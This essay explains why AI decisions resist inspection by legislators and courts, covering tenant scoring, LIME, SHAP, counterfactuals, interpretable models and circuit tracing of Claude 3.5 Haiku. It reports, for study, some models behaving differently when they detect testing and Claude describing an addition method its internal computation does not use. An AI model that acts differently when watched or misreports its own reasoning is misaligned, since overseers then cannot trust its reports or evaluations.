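# AI systems that legislators and courts cannot inspect: opacity, explanation, audit and the precedent of complex weapons

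## Three reasons an AI decision cannot be inspected

A decision is opaque when an outsider cannot establish the grounds for it. In debates about artificial intelligence, the outsiders who matter most are overseers, meaning the legislators, regulators, judges and civilian officials who must judge a system that other people built or run. Many AI systems now produce their results using millions or billions of numbers that a computer set by trial and correction, and even their engineers often cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output. Civilian officials faced a similar difficulty during the Cold War, when they had to decide on complex weapons that few of them could assess for themselves. The difficulty also arises in much smaller matters, such as an application for an apartment.

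In May 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, learned by email that a computer program had rejected her rental application. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the screening company SafeRent had given her 324 points, and the building's management required 443. SafeRent's eleven-page report did not explain how the company had calculated the score or what it measured. Louis had a low credit score and some card debt, but she also had a reference from her landlord of 17 years, who said she paid on time, and a government voucher that would cover part of the rent. She had no way to appeal. The management company told her that the software alone had decided, although the report showed that the management company had set the threshold. One of her lawyers said that landlords did not know how the score worked either.

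Louis sued in 2022, as one of a class of more than 400 Black and Hispanic tenants with vouchers. A judge in such a case has to deal with particular refusals, and so needs to know what SafeRent held about Louis and whether it was correct, which of those facts lowered the score, whether the law lets a landlord count them, and who chose 443. To answer these questions, the judge needs reasons and a record to test them against. Legislators write a rule for every tenant score, including those not yet built, so they need a property that a statute can define and an inspector can check, such as that the score predicts missed rent, or that voucher holders who pay reliably score as well as other tenants who do.

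The settlement of November 2024 served the second need much better than the first. SafeRent paid $2.3 million, admitted no wrongdoing, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers. Fortune (2024) reported that any new score must first be validated by a third party that the plaintiffs accept. An inspector could check whether SafeRent keeps both promises without knowing why Louis got 324 points.

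### Secrecy, expertise and the model itself

*How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the information scholar Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical literacy, and the way machine learning itself works. The distinction is useful to overseers because each source needs a different remedy.

Secrecy can prevent inspection of even a simple system. New York City assigns pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers, yet officials keep the process from parents (Cofone and Strandburg, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, 2026). The owner of a secret system knows the grounds of its decisions, or could work them out, so the natural remedy is a duty to disclose. Job applicants who sued the hiring-software company Eightfold want such a duty. They claim that it broke US credit-reporting law by not letting them see and correct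 the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as another case of secrecy because any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access.

Lack of technical literacy remains a barrier even after a system is disclosed. If SafeRent had given Louis its formula, she might well have needed a statistician to interpret it. The remedy is expert interpretation, which courts get from witnesses and legislatures from staff. But as Cofone points out in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), an overseer who cannot follow the expert may simply defer to the expert.

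Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from machine learning. Burrell argued that these systems optimise over very many variables at once, in a way that does not match the scale or style of human reasoning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opaque system. Some are opaque in practice, because they have so many connections that even a competent expert could never go through them all. Others are opaque in principle, because the system formed part of its own program from data and nobody, including its developers, can understand the result. Doing a calculation by hand helps show how an expert could see every step and still not have a reason for the decision.

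### A network with nine numbers

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. The inputs are numbers that describe a case. Units, also called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own, and passes the total to the next layer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a common design, a hidden unit passes on zero if its total is negative.

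A hypothetical network scores prospective tenants on two inputs, a credit rating and a debt burden, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepts applicants whose final score is above zero. One applicant has a credit rating of 0.4 and a debt burden of 0.6.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | (1.5 × 0.4) − (2.0 × 0.6) + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hidden unit B | (−1.0 × 0.4) + (2.5 × 0.6) − 0.5 | 0.6 |
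| Output | (2.0 × 0.2) − (1.5 × 0.6) + 0.3 | −0.2 |

The applicant is below zero and gets a refusal. Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm it.

The nine numbers (six weights and three constants) come from training. The developer starts with arbitrary values and a file of past tenants, marked +1 if they paid their rent and −1 if they did not. Suppose this applicant is in the file and did pay. The right answer is +1 and the network produced −0.2, so the error is −1.2. The training program moves each of the nine numbers a little in the direction that shrinks the error, with the largest changes to the numbers to which the output is most sensitive. With a step size of 0.05, for instance, the weight from unit B to the output goes from −1.5 to −1.464. After one such correction to all nine, the same applicant scores about 0.45 and gets the apartment. Real training repeats this over many examples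 until the errors stop falling.

Nobody wrote a rule for this network, but it is small enough for an analyst to derive one. While both hidden units are active, the output is 4.5 × credit − 7.75 × debt + 2.65. If the applicant's debt burden were below 0.36, unit B would fall to zero and the formula would be 3 × credit − 4 × debt + 1.9. So an extra unit of debt lowers the output almost twice as much for a heavily indebted applicant as for a lightly indebted one. The only available explanation is that these values made the errors small on past tenants. That accurately describes where the numbers came from, but a court that asks for reasons wants a consideration that somebody weighed and can defend, and there may never have been one.

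Older, rule-based software differs in this respect. A programmer writing a program to screen tenants might include the rule "decline if debts exceed half of yearly income". That rule is in the code, in terms a landlord would recognise. A judge can ask who chose one half and why, and a legislature can forbid the rule or change the fraction. Rules can be foolish. The Guardian reported that a program Arkansas used to allot home care found no problem with a patient's foot because the foot had been amputated. But a person can describe an error like that in one sentence, and its correction in another. Rule-based programs can also be secret, or so long that no one person has read them through, but they still contain rules that someone could find.

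### What scale adds

The small network switched between formulas as its units turned on and off. A network with a hundred hidden units can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 31 digits, and each pattern has its own formula. Large language models have far more units, and those units are more complicated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that the inner workings of such models "remain poorly understood".

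In large networks, single units often stand for nothing in particular, so an inspector cannot rely on interpreting each unit instead of the formulas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that, in different contexts, reacts to the name of a city, a date, a person's name or a piece of computer code. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions to hold them.

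A single unit can represent two features, for example by going positive for French text and negative for legal citations. A later unit that sets negative numbers to zero then detects the French, and another that flips the sign first detects the citations. This method fails only when both features occur together, which seldom happens if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as the two features become rarer, this kind of method recovers both almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear one, which can only multiply and add, misses at least half of the variation in each.

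A single meaning can also be spread across several units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied how language models recognise compound terms. They found neurons that responded to the right pair of words but also to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. No single neuron was reliable, but adding together the activations of three neurons identified one term almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues caution that the experiment is consistent with superposition but was not designed to prove that the model held more features than neurons.

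Even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on a model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that detected French text in a model with 70 million parameters, the model's prediction error rose by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same kind of intervention raised it by 0.2%. An overseer who found the French neuron in the larger model would have a good detector of French but would know very little about how the model uses that information.

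Scale also brings behaviour that nobody specified. The best-documented case is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025 staff found that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% after the launch of one model. The cause was a training reward that scored answers for how well they fitted an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The pattern then spread to answers where the personality was switched off, partly because the company had reused the model's own outputs as training material. Training of the next model began before staff found the cause, and that model also mentioned goblins.

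OpenAI had every weight, every training record and its own engineers, so neither secrecy nor illiteracy explains why the search took months. In its account, OpenAI describes comparing outputs, rewards and training data, but does not mention reading the weights. This is somewhat encouraging for an outside overseer, because a law can require a company to keep training records. But the search began with a quirk anyone could spot, and a slight, unintended preference for some tenants over others would be less obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, calls the behaviour of these models "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

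### What oversight presupposes, and who chooses opacity

Rost argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the thing overseen, an assumption that political theory rarely states. He borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which some forum must be able to obtain information about conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. With a neural network, an overseer with legal powers can obtain error rates and ban the product, but a justification is hard to get. A legislature can do a fair amount without one, because a statute can limit errors without regulating the mechanism. A court reviewing a single refusal can do much less. Human officials may also be unclear about their own reasons, but a court can at least question them.

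In Cofone's view, the technology is responsible for little of this opacity. An institution chooses which model to use, what the model should predict and what to publish about it, and the institution often benefits when outsiders cannot check those choices. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. They argue that a decision-maker who blames complexity has usually chosen the complex model, often for a small gain in performance over one that people could read directly.

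They are equally doubtful of the two standard defences of secrecy. The first is that people who know the criteria will game them. This is a serious danger only if the criteria are loose stand-ins for what the institution cares about, and applicants can change the relevant facts, can do so easily, and would be no more deserving afterwards. Seventeen years of paying rent on time meets almost none of these conditions. The second defence is trade secrecy, which exists so that developers can recover their investment. When a public body has commissioned a system and paid for its development, the developer has already recovered it.

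Cofone also argues that a company has options between publishing its source code and disclosing nothing. It can release the number of people accepted and refused in each group, then the pattern of errors, and let auditors see the code under a duty of confidence. He notes that in the litigation over UnitedHealth's care-prediction tool, the key figures had been in the company's own records for years.

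For tenant scores this argument seems right. The inputs are few, and a simple model could be used instead. Even if a statistician could have read SafeRent's formula in an afternoon, Louis would still have known nothing about it. But the disclosures that Cofone recommends first describe how a system behaves across many people, which helps a legislator more than it helps Louis. The argument is also weaker for larger models. Rost holds that disclosure is no longer the right remedy for the most capable models, because some of them detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone. The argument also weakens for a simpler reason, which is that no readable model can yet do what a large language model does with a file of documents. An institution that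 wants that work done therefore cannot choose a transparent model instead, but it can still choose whether to give a large language model a decision that somebody may later have to justify.

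## Explaining a decision from its inputs and outputs

An institution such as a lender can still explain what an opaque model did, even if its own engineers cannot read the model. Usually a separate program produces the explanation after the decision, which is called a post-hoc explanation. The most popular programs need no access to the model's weights. They alter an applicant's details, run the altered versions through the model and infer from the changes in score which details mattered.

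A feature attribution divides a single prediction into amounts, one for each input, but it does not make the model itself interpretable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. According to the survey, the amounts show what would happen if an input changed only when certain assumptions hold, and users rarely state those assumptions.

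### One refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to give each application a probability of refusal, and turns down any application above 0.60. The two facts that matter are high debt and a record of late payments.

| Applicant has | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.30 |
| High debt only | 0.50 |
| Late payments only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

One applicant has both high debt and late payments, and is refused a loan. High debt alone adds 0.20 to the baseline, and late payments alone add 0.10. If the two effects simply added up, the applicant would score 0.60 and narrowly qualify. The actual score is 0.90, and the extra 0.30 comes from having both problems together. A good explanation of the refusal would mention this combined effect.

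### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features removed, and gets the model's output for every copy. It gives each copy a weight that falls with distance from the original. Then it fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, with the nearest copies counting most. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

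Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The loan application has only four versions, one for each row of the table, and with two inputs the penalty can be left out. The analyst chooses how much weight each version gets, and nothing in the loan file makes one choice correct. If the weight halves with every change, the real application counts 1, the versions with one problem count ½ each and the version with neither counts ¼. The best fit is then 0.17 + 0.40 × high debt + 0.30 × late payments. If all four versions count equally, the coefficients fall to 0.35 and 0.25. If the weight falls very steeply with each change, they approach 0.50 and 0.40.

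LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and his co-authors tried it on a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist and was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were in the atheist group. A hint like this is enough to tell a developer where to look. Ribeiro and his co-authors also acknowledged that there may be no faithful simple formula when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggested telling users how well the formula fits.

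### SHAP

The method called SHAP removes the arbitrary weights by borrowing a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

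The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Software often fills in the unknown inputs with values from other people's files. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The formula therefore averages the change from adding i over every possible ordering.

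Two inputs can be added in two orders. Debt adds 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 if it comes after the late payments, which averages 0.35. Late payments add 0.10 if they come first and 0.40 if they come second, which averages 0.25. The two shares sum to 0.60, the gap between the applicant and the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley formula gives shares that add up to the prediction, gives nothing to an absent input, and never lowers an input's share when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Calculating the shares exactly requires every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut.

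The formula has split the 0.30 that came from the combination into two equal halves and added one to each input. Nobody could tell this from the result. A second lender's model might give 0.30 for neither problem, 0.65 for high debt only, 0.55 for late payments only and 0.90 for both. Here the two effects simply add together, and the Shapley shares are again 0.35 and 0.25. Unlike the first lender, the second refuses people for high debt alone, yet an applicant with both problems would get the same explanation from each. Some variants of SHAP report interactions separately and would show the 0.30, but twenty inputs form 190 pairs, more than most readers would work through.

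Experts can make the same mistake with more detailed displays. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A plot of SHAP values for similar patients rises with age, and the doctor would naturally conclude that the model assigns greater risk to older patients. But for one patient in the example, raising the age while holding everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The plot didn't show how age affects the shares of the prediction attributed to the other inputs.

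### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, rather than dividing responsibility for the decision among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time without anyone having to describe the model's internal logic.

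The ideal counterfactual alters as little as possible. Let x be the applicant's details, x′ an altered version, y′ the score the applicant would like, and d(x, x′) the distance between the two versions. The program looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises versions that miss the desired score, and the second penalises those that differ greatly from the real applicant. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

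In the loan example, the desired score is 0.40 and each changed fact adds a distance of 1. Changing nothing gives a total of 0.25λ, which is λ times the square of the 0.50 miss. Removing the high debt reaches the desired score and gives a total of 1. Removing the late payments gives 1 + 0.01λ, and removing both problems gives 2 + 0.01λ. When λ is above 4, removing the debt gives the lowest total. The applicant learns that with low debt the probability would have been 0.40 and the lender would have made the loan.

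With a desired score of 0.50, the same search would have picked the late payments. Both statements are true, and from the two together the applicant can learn that either problem alone was tolerable, which the Shapley shares did not reveal. An applicant given only one statement could infer a single cause. Wachter and colleagues note that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than the closest one, and that the choice should depend partly on what a person can change. Here, the applicant can pay down a debt but cannot undo last year's late payments.

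A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She decides to save for two years. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would do no harm and that being 34 makes no difference. Neither has to be true of a complex model, and she has no way to check. The researchers want lenders to attach a card stating the limits of the advice. On their sample card, based on German credit data, the advice to a refused applicant is to build up savings of 100 marks, but this works only if the applicant does not open a checking account, which someone setting up a savings account could easily do at the same time.

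### Methods that disagree

In the loan case, LIME and SHAP at least agree that debt mattered more. But for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then ran six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. They compared the methods in pairs, checking which inputs each ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One model was a neural network with seven inputs, trained on the records of 4,937 defendants to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On a model that sorted news articles,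 most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. About a third of their reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. About another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying in an overseer, because an explanation chosen for matching expectations cannot reveal that the model does something unexpected. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work, and 12 of them either followed a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

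Later, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tables of data and found that none was best in all conditions. Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models built from decision trees with linear models that made identical predictions. The SHAP and LIME explanations for the two kinds of model differed systematically on every dataset. A lender that replaced one model with the other would make the same decisions but give different reasons for them.

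How much this matters depends on who is explaining and to whom. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) reports a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. In cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, the person who supplies an explanation and the person who uses it both want it to be accurate. In adversarial settings, such as a tenant suing a screening company, they do not share that aim, and the company can run six methods and submit the most flattering result. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can make its explanations look innocent when the model is not.

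### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP is popular largely because of its mathematical guarantees. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of these guarantees, completeness and linearity, have a serious drawback. Completeness means that the shares sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each share depends only on that input's effect.

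Suppose a user wants to know whether a small rise in debt would raise or lower the score. According to the theorem, any family of models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network contains two models with identical attributions, one whose score would rise and one whose score would fall. A user who sees only the attributions cannot tell which model produced them, so no way of reading them can guarantee better results than guessing. The two lenders with shares of 0.35 and 0.25 are a small example of this problem. The proof also covers whether a model reacts to an input at all, which is what a court would ask about race or sex.

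This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. The researchers therefore tested five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 cases. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded the model's output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another method with both guarantees, did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at the case itself, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images.

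The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated. It presents attribution to groups of inputs as more promising.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a reasonably smooth model with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. For the loan model, four queries give the whole table. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a similar proposal by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author, who want researchers to design and test each explanation for a stated use.

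Existing methods are good enough for some uses. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends that a fraud-detection system log SHAP values for every transaction, which takes less than 50 milliseconds, and produce counterfactuals when a customer disputes a blocked payment. This seems sensible as record-keeping, because if one input's share doubles overnight, somebody should investigate even if it is unclear what the share means.

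### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant turned down for credit usually wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, but the lender may not know either. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in a white paper that an opaque scoring model makes it hard for the institution using it to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot settle whether a decision was mistaken. They count a loan decision as mistaken if it departs from what the applicant's true details warrant, given the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with £50 less debt. The applicant can reasonably object that £50 should not matter, so one of the two decisions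 must be wrong. But the mistake may be approving the imaginary applicant with less debt. LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model's estimates are probably off for this applicant or similar ones, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Since most models make some errors, neither finding is a reason to reverse this refusal.

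Their proofs cover LIME, counterfactuals and a third method called Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to determine the decision. They do not cover SHAP, although the researchers expect their conclusion to hold more widely. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that suppressor variables pose for various popular attribution methods. These variables have no association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from another input.

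Suppose a bank's computers sometimes record a payment as late by mistake, and the lender has a count of these failures. A good model subtracts the failures from the recorded late payments. The failures are unrelated to whether a customer will repay, yet an attribution method will give them a share of the model's output, and a reviewer who sees that share may fault a sound decision. Similarly, *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs. A non-zero share for race is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the model penalises anyone for their race. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such judgements require knowledge of what causes what in the data, which current attribution methods cannot supply.

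The explanation may still persuade people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system, whether or not the system was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence. If the late payments in the loan file belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant can prove it and the lender can run the model again without them. The probability then drops to 0.50, which reverses the refusal. An applicant can also present facts that the model did not use, as Mary Louis did with a reference from her landlord. In both situations the applicant can win without anyone knowing how the model works.

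The third kind of evidence comes from comparing models, since a developer could usually have trained many equally good ones from the same data. Suppose the lender trains ten, and six refuse the applicant while four accept. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the ten models are wrong. Unless the lender has some reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that its decision was mistaken is at least 40%. Training the extra models costs more than producing a SHAP chart, and lenders will not want to disclose the results, but they bear directly on whether to reverse the decision.

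### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models from the start. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the reader does not know which. Rudin also disputed that a model must be opaque to be accurate. In her view, simple models usually do about as well when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. She proposed barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

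One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The rules may be unfair, but a judge can see without SHAP that they treat young men differently from young women, and can ask whether the law allows it.

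The study by Krishna's team supports Rudin on accuracy, although it was not about this question. Its logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability, and its neural network each reproduced COMPAS ratings with 84% accuracy. On German credit data, the logistic regression reached 74%, against 70% for the neural network and 75% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The test set had 200 applicants, so the forest's lead over the logistic regression amounts to about two people. The existence of many equally good models also supports Rudin's view. If accuracy does not decide between them, as Freiesleben and his co-authors observe, a lender may choose on other grounds, such as whether people can read the model.

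Defenders of complex models usually reply that these models are often more accurate, and that in some fields lower accuracy means losing lives or a great deal of money. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that where interpretability is too costly or technically out of reach, regulators should concentrate on validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable and consistent. The essay offers no experiments, and it accepts that validation must not become an excuse for opacity. This position is reasonable for a medical scanner, but it does less for someone refused a loan. If a validated model misjudges 5% of applicants, the validation report does not help any applicant show that they are in that 5%.

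Rudin's case is harder to make for images and language. A single pixel doesn't mean something to a reader the way a column headed "late payments" does, and the meaning of a word in a long letter may depend on everything around it. Her group has built image classifiers that compare patches of a new picture with stored patches from training pictures and decide from the matches. A person can inspect the matches, although a neural network still determines what counts as similar. The networks in *Sum-of-Parts* build their predictions from groups of inputs, so the credit given to each group is part of the calculation rather than a later estimate. A reader can see which parts of a picture or text contributed to the prediction, but not why they did.

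A lender that needs a large language model to read bank statements could still limit it to filling in two boxes, one for high debt and one for late payments, and citing the page where it found each fact. The table of four probabilities would then determine the decision. The language model would remain opaque, but the applicant could check both boxes against the statements, and anyone could read the table.

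## Reading a model's internals and its stated reasoning

Unlike a credit score, which has a few inputs with clear meanings, a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements takes in many tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A file of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million pairs that might matter in combination, compared with 190 for a score with twenty inputs. Deleting one token to test its effect seldom reveals much, because the same fact often appears elsewhere in the file. The model also produces its output one token at a time, so a full set of attributions would need a separate explanation for each output token.

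Agents are even harder to explain. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or running code it wrote. By the fiftieth step, much of its input is its own earlier output. A ranking of input words doesn't help an investigator much in finding out at which step things went wrong or what the agent was trying to do.

Language models offer two kinds of evidence that SHAP and LIME do not use. Researchers with access to the weights can study a model's internal activity to try to identify the computations inside the trained network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Many models also write out their working before they answer, and anyone who has the transcript can read this chain of thought.

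### Sorting activity into features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to undo superposition, the packing of many features into fewer units. It learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set.

Suppose a layer has just two units, and the model has packed three features into them. French text adds (1, 0) to the two activations, a legal citation adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a complaint adds (−0.5, −0.87). An investigator observes (−1, 1.74). This is exactly twice the pattern for a legal citation. But it is also one part French, three parts legal citation and one part complaint, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The activations alone cannot settle which description is right. The autoencoder chooses between them because its training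 minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets the price of using features. Both descriptions reproduce the activations perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 2 and the second a total of 5. The autoencoder therefore reports a legal citation and nothing else. That is usually sensible, since most passages are about only a few things, but it is an assumption about the model.

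In practice the autoencoder must also learn the patterns themselves from many examples, without being given labels for them. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and choose a label that fits. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's interpretability research, its team first did this in October 2023 on a single-layer model. By May 2024 it had extracted many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

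### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A list of active features does not show how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time.

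The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model that people can partly read, but it is an imperfect copy. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the features missed, as error terms that nobody can interpret.

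They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output token. Despite the name, it is not a feature attribution, because it shows the steps between the inputs and the output. Each active feature is a point on the graph, and the arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the arrows arriving at t add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program reduces the number of points about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, after which the researchers group similar features by hand.

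Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One was approximate, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the final digits, going from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

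When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of doing sums emerged separately as training adjusted the weights.

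A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the activity of some features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They tested the final-digit feature on an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it was also active. The model correctly predicted 1995 as the year of publication, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

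A medical example is closer to the decisions overseers care about. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model suggested asking her about visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this suggestion ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. With those features suppressed, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile disorder. Here the model's written rationale also cited pre-eclampsia, so it agreed with the internal reasoning. A reader with only the written explanations for the sum and the patient could not have told which one matched the model's internal reasoning.

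Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from that quarter. Even the case studies explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also do not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A graph could therefore show that a line in a bank statement affected the answer, but not why the model drew on that line.

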